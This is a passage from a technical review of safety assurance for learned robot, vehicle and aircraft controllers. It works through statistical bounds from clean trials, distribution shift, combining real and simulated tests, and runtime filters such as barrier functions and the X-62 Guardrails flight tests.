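People are harder to model than machines. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, observes that uncertainty about other road users is typically large because nobody knows their future movements. Assumptions about people can also change what can be proved, as in a benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot, who can comply with more or less acceleration. When CORA's developers assumed an intermediate acceleration, they proved the system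 safe for two of four initial rates of descent. When they assumed the worst permitted acceleration, they proved it safe for one and found violations for the other three.

The premise about sensors usually fails abruptly. The bounds in the VIA study allow each reading to be wrong by up to 0.01, which covers ordinary noise. But if a laser scanner measures the distance to the wall behind a glass door instead of to the door itself, the reading is wrong by metres, and the calculated range of commands no longer applies to the policy.

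Even if the proof is correct, a robot can hit an object that the specification doesn't cover. For example, if the specification requires a minimum distance from every obstacle on a map, the robot can satisfy it while driving into an unmapped cable hanging across a corridor. Stricter specifications can rule out useful actions. Krasowski notes that a poorly chosen definition of collision avoidance may leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection.

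Ordinary engineering decisions can make the last premise false even in good weather with working sensors. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and a tolerance of 0.0001 so that borderline counterexamples would get the same verdict each time. One of the four closed-loop tools, immrax, analyses each controller as if it reacted continuously, although the benchmark controllers update their commands only at intervals. The verifier itself can also be unreliable. According to its developers, SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, sometimes reports that a limit holds on the basis of sampling, without a proof.

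Krasowski points out that every update to a policy requires a new verification. A policy that keeps learning on the machine therefore loses its proof the first time its weights change, as it would after any other change to the code. Fulton and Platzer's theorem still holds after retraining, because it concerns the set of permitted actions, not the network that chooses among them.

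## Statistical evidence from simulated and real trials

Statistical evidence requires only a way to run the policy many times and recognise failures, whereas a closed-loop proof requires equations for the machine and limits on every disturbance. Statistical methods can therefore cover a large network in a complicated simulator, or a real robot for which nobody has exact equations. A sample of runs can support an upper bound on how often the policy fails, but it cannot rule failure out.

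### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of N runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than some limit ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who wants such a policy to pass the test with a probability of at most δ therefore needs

(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

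With ε = δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 4.605 / 0.01005 = 458.2, so 459 runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of runs. For small ε, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 3/ε at 95 per cent confidence.

| Failure probability is at most | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
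| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more runs, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The formula does not depend on the number of network weights or state variables, so sampling remains possible when computing reachable sets runs out of memory.

The result contains two nested probabilities. The inner one, ε, is the chance that the next run fails, and the outer one, δ, is the chance that an unsafe policy produced a series of runs without failures by luck. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the inner probability can be undesirable in safety-critical applications, because the limits hold for most conditions, not all. A robot that makes 200 runs a day could fail twice a day and still satisfy a bound of 1 per cent on ε.

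Each failure during the test raises the bound. After 500 runs, the 95 per cent bound is 0.6 per cent with no failures, about 0.9 per cent with one and 1.3 per cent with two. The engineer may repair the policy and start a new test, but every new test is another chance to pass by luck. A policy that fails in just over 1 per cent of runs passes a 459-run test about once in a hundred attempts. If a team tests a hundred such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent.

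### Training until the samples are clean

Statistical model checking applies this reasoning to a simulator. A program draws random scenarios, runs the policy in each and checks the run against the written limits. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, such as the sensor error at every time step. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 published policies for four simulated walking robots this way, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent, and 19 failed. They took the safety limit from each task's reward function, which adds a bonus as long as the robot stays in an acceptable state.

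Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use the failures to improve the policy. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It trains the policy on a small set of scenarios until the policy meets every limit in all of them.
2. It draws new scenarios from the current operating region and runs the policy in each.
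3. If any run breaks a limit or falls below the promised performance, the program adds that scenario to the training set and returns to step 1.
4. If every run is clean, the program enlarges the operating region in one direction and starts again. If it cannot find a policy that passes in the larger region, it returns to the last one that passed and stops expanding in that direction.

The procedure ends when the region can't grow in any direction. It produces a frozen policy and the operating region in which the statistical guarantee applies.

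The team used a simulated cart-pole with four state variables and a simulated quadrotor with twelve. In each case the program started from a region that control theory had certified for a linear controller, assuming the machine follows a linear model. The final regions were 6.14 times larger for the cart-pole and 224 times larger for the quadrotor. The method maximises volume, which grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If both figures are ratios of volume, each region grew by an average factor of about 1.57 along each axis, since 1.57⁴ is about 6.1 and 1.57¹² is about 224. The guarantee for the original region was a proof about a simplified model, while the guarantee for the enlarged region is a 1 per cent bound on failures in a more realistic simulator.

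The training method is an evolution strategy, which finds better weights differently from reinforcement learning. In each round it makes many copies of the network with small random changes, runs complete episodes with each copy, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored well, without estimating the value of individual actions. The bound does not depend on the training method, so the team could test reinforcement learning policies with the same procedure. They trained four as baselines, all using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with domain randomisation. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each policy broke a safety limit.

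| Baseline | Addition to SAC | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC-Lyapunov | reward based on a Lyapunov function | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | adjustable penalty for breaking limits | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC-Residual | learned correction to a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

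The policies from the evolution strategy broke no limit in any of the sampled scenarios, so their violation rate is at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Every baseline failed verification, including those whose training took safety into account. The Lagrangian method, which many engineers would choose for its explicit safety limit, had the lowest violation rate of the baselines on the cart-pole and by far the highest on the quadrotor. According to Curcio and colleagues, the training curves of all four baselines had levelled off at comparable average returns, so the curves did not show these differences.

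The comparison favored the evolution strategy, which used up to 1,000 processor cores for 14 hours on the quadrotor, or 32 hours for a version trained with noise, while each baseline trained for about ten hours on a single core. The baselines also trained without the loop that feeds failures back into training. The results are good evidence that training with a safety limit does not by itself produce a policy that passes verification, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning could pass with the same loop and similar computing resources.

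The loop also raises the problem of repeated tests, since the program tries one policy after another until one passes. The team restarts the sampling after every correction and claims the guarantee only for the final policy. A larger sample gives further protection. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report that their version of the test requires well over 1,000 scenarios without a failure, although 459 would be enough for a single attempt. A policy with a failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 0.004 per cent chance of passing 1,000 runs, so even in 200 attempts the chance of any such policy passing would be less than 1 per cent.

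### From the simulator to a cart and a drone

Curcio and colleagues then ran three controllers on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor: the original linear controller, the evolved policy, and the version trained with random errors in its sensor readings and commands. They tested each machine in still air and in front of a high-power fan.

On the cart-pole, each run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and began with the cart 10, 20 or 28 cm from its target. The noise-trained policy settled in 58 to 86 steps in all six combinations of distance and airflow. The linear controller took more than 900 steps in five of the six, and the policy trained without noise took 699 to 1,000. The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a 4 by 4 by 2.5 m indoor cage. The noise-trained policy had the smallest average tracking error with and without the fan, while the linear controller failed when the fan was on.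 The linear controller's certification from control theory applied only to a linear model without a fan.

The team did not fly any of the baselines that had failed verification. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the hardware tests cannot show whether verification separates policies that are safe on the real machine from unsafe ones. A policy that broke limits in 5 per cent of simulated scenarios might have flown the same course without trouble. Curcio and colleagues also do not state how many hardware runs they made, so the tests do not support a bound on the real failure rate.

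After the first stage of training, each policy had passed verification in the small original region. But the first-stage policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart-pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, whereas the final policies did. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware and that its size can indicate whether a policy is ready. The comparison shows that a policy can satisfy a 1 per cent bound in one simulator and crash in another, but it does not isolate the effect of the region, because the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios.

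Statistical evidence about a learned controller applies only to the exact weights that were tested. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers often compress a network after training to fit it on a small processor, which invalidates any statistical guarantee for the original. They avoid this problem by searching for small networks from the start. Their policies have two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units and occupy between 0.5 and 7.5 kB of memory, so the tested network runs on the machine unchanged.

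### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. The tree-based cart-pole policy, for example, failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Falsification uses a search program instead, which scores each run by how close it came to breaking a limit, for example by the smallest distance to an obstacle, and changes the scenario to reduce that distance. For the braking vehicle, the program would lower the grip and raise the speed until the vehicle hit the obstacle.

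A search of this kind may return a failure that requires a very unlikely combination of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead. It trains a second program to choose the disturbances, rewarding it for causing a failure and penalizing it for each improbable disturbance. The result is the most probable sequence of events leading to a failure that the search can find, which an engineer can study to repair the policy.

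Neither method measures how often failures happen. If a search finds a collision in 500 of 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the failure rate in service is 50 per cent, because the search chose those runs for their danger. A search that finds no failures doesn't justify the zero-failure bound either, because its runs are not independent draws from the conditions of use and may all have missed the part of the space where failures occur. The training loop above separates finding failures from estimating their rate by adding counterexamples to the training set and basing the guarantee on fresh random scenarios.

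Importance sampling can estimate a rate from deliberately dangerous runs, because it corrects for the way they were chosen. Suppose that one road in 10,000 is icy, and that the vehicle always collides on ice and never elsewhere. An engineer simulates 1,000 runs and makes half of them icy. Ice is then 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each collision counts for only 1/5,000 of a run. About 500 collisions give an estimate of

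(500 / 5,000) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Chance variation in this estimate is only about 3 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly ten million runs for the same precision.

The correction depends on the assumed frequency of ice. If one road in 100 is actually icy, the true collision rate is a hundred times higher than the estimate, and more simulated runs would not reveal the error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) notes that researchers have used importance sampling to attach statistical confidence to the safety of self-driving software, but that the real distribution of environments is difficult to model and errors in it can bias the guarantee. The problem is worse for hazards that the simulator never produces, because there are no runs to reweight.

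### Certificates learned from samples

The zero-failure bound applies to a policy that engineers fixed before they drew the test scenarios. If they use the same samples to fit something and to test it, they need more of them, because a flexible enough function will fit any sample. The scenario approach from control theory calculates how many more. For a convex problem with m adjustable parameters and no violated samples, the requirement is

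Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With m = 1 only the first term remains, and the condition is the zero-failure bound again. With ten parameters and ε = δ = 1%, the number of samples rises from 459 to almost 1,900. Researchers describe results of this form as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the tolerated failure rate ε.

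In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use the scenario approach to find out where a policy is safe as well as how often. They train a policy from camera images, record 1,000 runs and fit two barrier certificates to them, one strict and one lenient. If a state satisfies only the lenient certificate, the samples are not enough to settle whether it is safe. They then train the policy in a second phase, starting from initial states that tend to lead to these uncertain states.

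The result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the policy breaks its limits. For a simulated four-legged robot, the range narrowed from 11–41 per cent after the first phase to 9–18 per cent after the second. The same amount of additional ordinary training left it at 20–45 per cent. For a simulated cart-pole, the range narrowed from 21–48 to 10–15 per cent. An upper bound of 15 per cent is still far too high for most physical machines. Counting failures in 1,000 runs would also give the overall rate to within about five percentage points at the same confidence, so the certificates are mainly useful for showing which states are doubtful. All the experiments were in simulation.

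Other PAC methods start from a single time step. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) uses samples of the disturbance to limit the chance that the machine becomes unsafe at the next step, then extends the result to a chosen number of steps. The extension weakens the guarantee, which can shrink from 1 − ε for one step to (1 − ε)^K over K steps. At 50 steps a second, a guarantee of 99 per cent per step falls to 0.7 per cent after ten seconds. Keeping it at 99 per cent over those ten seconds would require a failure probability of about 0.00002 per step, and therefore almost 230,000 clean samples even for the simple bound.

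*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) combines samples with a proof to limit how much the safety guarantee shrinks over time. The samples bound the probability that the machine reaches a target region within a finite number of steps. The proof shows that the machine can't leave this region once it arrives, so the guarantee stops shrinking. Curcio and colleagues avoid multiplying probabilities across steps by sampling complete runs, but their bound covers only runs of the sampled length.

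### When deployment differs from the sample

All of these bounds require the test scenarios to come from the same distribution as the conditions of use. For a machine in unpredictable conditions, this is the weakest premise of the argument, although Prashant and Easwaran call it a trivial assumption.

It is possible to calculate what a departure from it costs. Let P be the distribution of scenarios in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of scenarios. The scenarios in which the policy fails are one such set, so

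failure probability in deployment ≤ failure probability in the test + d ≤ ε + d.

If the test contained only dry roads, but 5 per cent of the roads in deployment are icy and everything else is the same, d is 0.05 and a bound of 1 per cent becomes 6 per cent. A vehicle that fails in 1 per cent of dry runs and collides on every icy road has a failure rate of 5.95 per cent, just below that bound. On a day when every road is icy, d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it excludes no failure rate.

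The sum can also be far too pessimistic, because d measures how much the conditions differ, whether or not the difference affects safety. Suppose grip ranged evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 in the test and ranges evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 on the real roads. A quarter of the real roads then lie outside the tested range, so d is 0.25 and the bound rises to 26 per cent. But the vehicle that brakes from 15 m/s with 40 m available stops in time whenever the grip is at least 0.29, so it would not collide on any of these roads.

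Small errors in a disturbance model can also produce a large d, because a scenario includes the disturbance at every step. If the simulated and real noise differ by a total variation distance of only 0.001 per step, the distance over 500 independent steps can be as much as 0.39. Curcio and colleagues simulated random errors in readings and commands, but not a steady stream of air from a fan, so their bound gave no useful assurance for the fan tests. The good results in those hardware tests are still evidence of robustness, independent of the bound.

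An engineer can estimate part of d, for example from weather records, but not the part that comes from unknown unknowns. The bound ε + d still holds when there are unknown unknowns, but the value of d is not known.

Engineers can add more hazards to the simulated distribution, but averaging over scenarios can hide failures on a rare hazard, as it can in domain randomisation. If ice makes up 0.1 per cent of simulated scenarios, a policy that crashes on every icy road has a 63 per cent chance of passing a test of 459 runs. It would still be true that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. A separate series of 459 runs on ice would reveal the problem on the first run, and it would support a claim about ice that does not depend on how often ice occurs.

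### Laboratory runs and road miles

The same arithmetic applies to tests on real machines, where each run takes time and may damage hardware. If 500 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, runs often fail, and the VIA navigation robot collided in 8 per cent of its 500 laboratory trials. According to Badithela and colleagues, researchers typically report a robot policy's success rate from only 20 to 40 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent after 20 trials and 7 per cent after 40, at the same confidence level.

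Fatal road accidents are rare, so a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles cause fewer than one per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) introduced this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and obtained 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

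Assuming that a fleet will have no deaths is also optimistic. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none, so most such fleets would fail this test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 vehicles about 400 years.

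Testing the rate of more frequent events requires less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate. Kalra and Paddock call such figures a theoretical lower bound because the calculation assumes that the vehicles never fail during the test. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about either deaths or injuries. The calculation also assumes that every mile is drawn from the same mix of conditions. If a fleet avoids snow, even 300 million miles of driving provide no evidence about snow, and a software update during those years may make the earlier miles invalid as evidence.

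Some researchers object that the calculation is based only on the distance driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher therefore considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

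How much a clean test shows depends on how likely a flaw seemed beforehand. Suppose that a robot is either sound, with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, or flawed, with a rate of 5 per cent, and that it completes 59 runs without failing. If engineers had good reason to put the chance of a flaw at 10 per cent before the test, it falls to 0.6 per cent. If they had put it at 90 per cent, it is still 32 per cent. A proof about the policy or a thorough search for failures can therefore reduce the number of real runs a team needs, but only as far as that earlier evidence is credible. The same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

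### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, while real trials are unbiased but scarce. Badithela and colleagues combine them in a method called SureSim. They run a small number n of trials on the real robot, repeat each in a simulated copy of the same scene, and run many additional simulations of other scenes from the same distribution. One version of their estimate is

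average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs.

The second term corrects for the simulator's bias. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 1,000 additional simulations. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The correction is −4/50, or −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 82 per cent.

The method gains precision when the two results in a pair usually agree, because their difference then varies less than the real result alone. If the simulated and real outcomes in the example disagree in six of the 50 pairs, the standard error falls from 5.7 to 4.9 percentage points. Without simulation, the team would have needed about 68 real trials to reach that standard error. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, the differences would vary more than the real results, and the combined estimate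 would be less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone.

In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues saved 20 to 25 per cent of the hardware trials otherwise needed for a similar bound. They also report a case in which the gap between simulator and reality was so large that simulation did not help. They tested policies for robot arms, including one trained by imitation, and measured average performance, not safety. The method makes no assumption about how the policy was trained. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical idea to fine manipulation and builds the simulated scenes with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from images.

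Adding simulated trials to real ones helps much less when failures are rare. Simulation can bound the rate of real failures that also occur in the simulated copy of the run as tightly as the engineer likes, but only the paired real trials provide evidence about failures that the simulator misses. If n pairs contain no such failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their rate is about 3/n. After 500 clean real runs, that bound is about 0.6 per cent, and even a million clean simulations would not lower it unless the engineer had some other reason to believe that the simulator contains every hazard that matters.

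## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Engineers use proofs and trials to assess a policy before it enters service. Runtime assurance adds a monitor that checks the system as it runs and corrects or replaces the policy's command when the system nears a safety limit. Engineers who use it accept that the policy may sometimes issue a dangerous command, and they try to block that command before it reaches the brakes or motors.

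In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software only compared the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre with the terrain, without using a model of the pilot.

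### Why the monitor does not need to model the policy

A learned policy can take the place of that pilot, as a source of commands that nobody has verified. The monitor needs a model of the machine, a list of safety limits and a backup controller. Call a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits from that state onwards. The safety argument then runs as follows:

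1. The machine starts in a recoverable state.
2. At each time step, the monitor predicts the state that the policy's command would produce. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through.
3. If it is not, the backup controller issues the command instead, and the machine moves to another recoverable state.

The machine is therefore in a recoverable state at every step, whatever the policy does. For the braking vehicle, the monitor only has to check that the distance to the obstacle will still be at least v²/(2μg) after the next step. This check is the same whether the policy has a thousand weights or a hundred million.

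According to Hobbs and colleagues, a more complex policy does not make the monitor harder to verify, and engineers do not have to verify it again when they change the policy.

The difficulty is identifying which states are recoverable. For a vehicle braking in a straight line, the formula for stopping distance is enough, but most machines have no such formula. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the set of recoverable states numerically, becomes infeasible beyond four state variables.

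A monitor can avoid calculating the whole set of safe states by simulating the backup controller from one state at a time. The state passes if the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe. For example, a road vehicle can end at a standstill, an aeroplane can end up circling, and a spacecraft can end up coasting in a safe orbit. However, the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise and model errors as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

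### From Simplex to predictive filters

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described the Simplex architecture in the mid-1990s as a way to make complex industrial software dependable and easy to upgrade. It normally uses a high-performance controller and switches to a backup controller when a monitor predicts a safety violation.

Engineers disagree about what needs verification in such a system. Some verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switch. Others allow an unverified backup controller, even a neural network, as long as the monitor checks every plan it proposes. In the second approach, the machine stores the last plan that passed and follows it if no new plan passes.

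A simple switch between the learned policy and the backup controller can make control alternate between them. When a vehicle reaches the safety boundary, the backup controller brakes hard, the margin grows, and the policy regains command and accelerates back toward the boundary. Engineers call this cycle chatter, and it wears out actuators and disturbs passengers. A latched switch prevents it by leaving the backup controller in command until a separate condition is met, such as a standstill or a human operator's approval.

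**Shielding** brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues count the 2018 shield of Alshiekh and colleagues among the earliest provably safe methods. That shield starts from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters before the door is open". A program converts the rules into an automaton and checks actions against it. The policy submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one, or a random safe action if none is safe. The time to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method is limited to small problems whose states a program can list. A shield can also protect a system during training, as the backup controller does for the Real-DRL robot of Mao and colleagues.

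**Barrier-function filters** correct commands gradually. A control barrier function, unlike a barrier certificate, restricts the commands themselves. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced this kind of filter in 2014 and applied it to adaptive cruise control. At every time step, their method solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the requested one.

**Predictive filters** look several steps ahead. They search for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's command, respects every limit and ends in a safe region where a known controller can keep the machine indefinitely. The machine carries out the first command, then the filter searches again. If a search fails, the machine follows the rest of the previous sequence as a backup. The search takes so much computation that engineers often have to use linear models for fast machines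 subject to disturbances. Moving people and vehicles add another difficulty because they make the safe final region change over time.

### A barrier filter on the braking vehicle

For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, let the margin be

h = d − v²/(2μg),

the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. This is the earlier barrier certificate with its sign reversed, so the vehicle can still stop as long as h is not negative. The filter lets h fall, but no faster than αh per second, where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. A large margin may therefore shrink quickly, while a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

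If the vehicle decelerates at a rate b, the distance d shrinks at the rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at the rate vb/(μg). The margin h therefore changes at the rate −v + vb/(μg). Requiring this to be at least −αh gives

b ≥ μg(1 − αh/v).

When the right-hand side is negative, the filter requires no braking. At h = 0, it requires full braking, μg. The table shows the minimum braking required for a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, with μ = 0.7 and α = 1 per second.

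| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 23.6 m | none |
| 31.4 m | 15 m | none (threshold) |
| 26.4 m | 10 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 21.4 m | 5 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 16.4 m | 0 m | 6.9 m/s² (full) |

The filter raises the policy's braking command to the minimum when it is too low and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α = 2, the filter begins to intervene at 23.9 m, and for very large α it behaves like a Simplex switch that does not act until 16.4 m.

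The margin has to include the stopping distance. If h were just the distance d, it would shrink at the speed v however hard the vehicle braked, so the formula for its rate of change would contain no command for the filter to correct. Aircraft pose a similar problem, because rolling changes the direction of flight only after a delay. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) build the margin in stages so that the filter can use roll as well as pitch and acceleration, and they test the method in simulation.

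Suppose the filter assumes μ = 0.7 but the road is icy, with μ = 0.2. At 40 m the filter calculates a margin of 23.6 m, whereas the true margin is −17.3 m. If the filter waits until its calculated h reaches zero, it brakes at 16.4 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12.7 m/s. With α = 1 the filter starts braking at 31.4 m, which lowers the impact speed to about 10.6 m/s but doesn't prevent the collision.

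Molnar and colleagues warn that a filter loses its formal guarantee if engineers simply limit its commands to what the actuators can deliver. An icy road has the same effect, because the filter commands up to 6.9 m/s² and the tyres deliver only 2.0 m/s².

The designer can avoid the error by requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance in a stated range, which here means assuming the lowest grip in that range. Using μ = 0.2 makes the filter safe on both ice and dry asphalt. But if the sensors detect obstacles at 40 m, the filter has to keep the vehicle below 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) even on a dry road.

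### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by what they do to an unsafe action. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and is 21.4 m from the obstacle. The filter then requires at least 4.6 m/s² of braking, but the policy outputs 2 m/s².

- Action replacement discards the request and substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random value between 4.6 and 6.9.
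- Action projection picks the safe action closest to the request, 4.6. The barrier filter above works this way.
- Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it can only request values from 4.6 to 6.9. Fulton and Platzer's set of permitted actions is a mask.

The team compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, with two state variables, and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six. For each task, they calculated one set of recoverable states and used it for all three methods, so the definition of safety was the same. They trained policies with five learning algorithms, running each ten times with different random seeds.

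The policies with a filter never broke a limit during or after training, while those without one still broke limits after their training had levelled off. The theory predicts the filtered policies' perfect record, because the simulated disturbances came from the same bounded range assumed in the filter's design. The result confirms that the software worked as intended, but provides no evidence about disturbances outside that range.

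The differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor task. Action replacement, which substituted random safe actions, earned the highest average reward and relied least on interventions. Projection did worse, even though it changes each command as little as possible. One reason is that it puts the machine at the edge of what is permitted, which can leave very few safe commands at the next step. Small numerical errors can then make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so projection still needs a backup controller.

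Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. For continuous commands, the team's version requires the permitted values to form a box centred on the full range, which can exclude many safe commands.

The policies performed best and needed the fewest interventions when training deducted a penalty from the reward each time the filter changed a command. With this penalty, they earned more reward than the average unfiltered policy. Without it, a policy receives the same reward whether it avoids a danger itself or the filter corrects its command, so training does less to teach it to avoid the danger. In either case, the guarantee holds only while the filter checks the policy's commands before they reach the machine.

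Two small simulated tasks are not enough to show which method is best for a car or an aircraft. Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it is simple, but they would use projection where engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

### The Guardrails flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a runtime filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing control software. The team made five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. To the team's knowledge, nobody had previously flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

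Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as h. It then blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

λ is close to 0 far from the limits and equals 1 at h = 0. The constant β determines how quickly the weight of the backup manoeuvre rises as h falls. If h were in metres and β were 0.2, the backup would have a weight of 5 per cent at a margin of 15 m and 37 per cent at 5 m. The method needs no optimisation. It also needs no derivatives of the simulated path, which take a lot of computation for a model with eight state variables like this one.

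The model treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air, with its nose pointing exactly in the direction of flight and its controls responding with a simple lag. The team imposed limits on load (the g-forces on the pilot), altitude and position, separately and in combination. Pilots then tried to exceed these limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g | measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g |
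| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | aircraft stayed inside, with mild oscillation near the limits |
| Geofence (a boundary in the airspace) | flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
| Geofence and altitude floor | approached both at once in a descent | aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
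| Geofence, altitude and load | attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | geofence and floor held, with slight excesses in load |

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails completed all 14 test points, although the measured load briefly exceeded its limits. Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, and in the model the actual load can never overshoot the command. The real actuators are more complicated than the model, so the load did overshoot. This was harmless, and an extra margin on the command could keep the load within its limits.

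The oscillation, by contrast, occurred because λ rose and fell as the pilot pushed towards the floor, so control passed rapidly back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. The team could have reduced the effect by giving the backup more weight, but decided that the pilot should keep adequate authority. Guardrails also activated relatively far above the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard that none of the limits covered.

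A human pilot flew all the reported tests. The paper's introduction claims that Guardrails also supervises AI-based flight controllers, but the experiments include neither a learned policy nor an autopilot. Learned policies have flown the X-62 in separate dogfight trials.

The safety theorem also applies to learned policies. It requires only that the requested commands do not jump when the state changes slightly. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but decision trees, such as the policies of König and colleagues, do not.

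The experimental evidence applies less well to a learned policy. A pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits tests the filter severely, probably more so than a competent policy would. But a network can change its command at every time step, faster than a pilot can move a stick, and rapid changes could excite actuator behaviour that the model omits. A policy trained together with the filter might also learn to fly for long periods along a limit, where the oscillation occurred. Only flights with a learned policy could show whether these effects matter.

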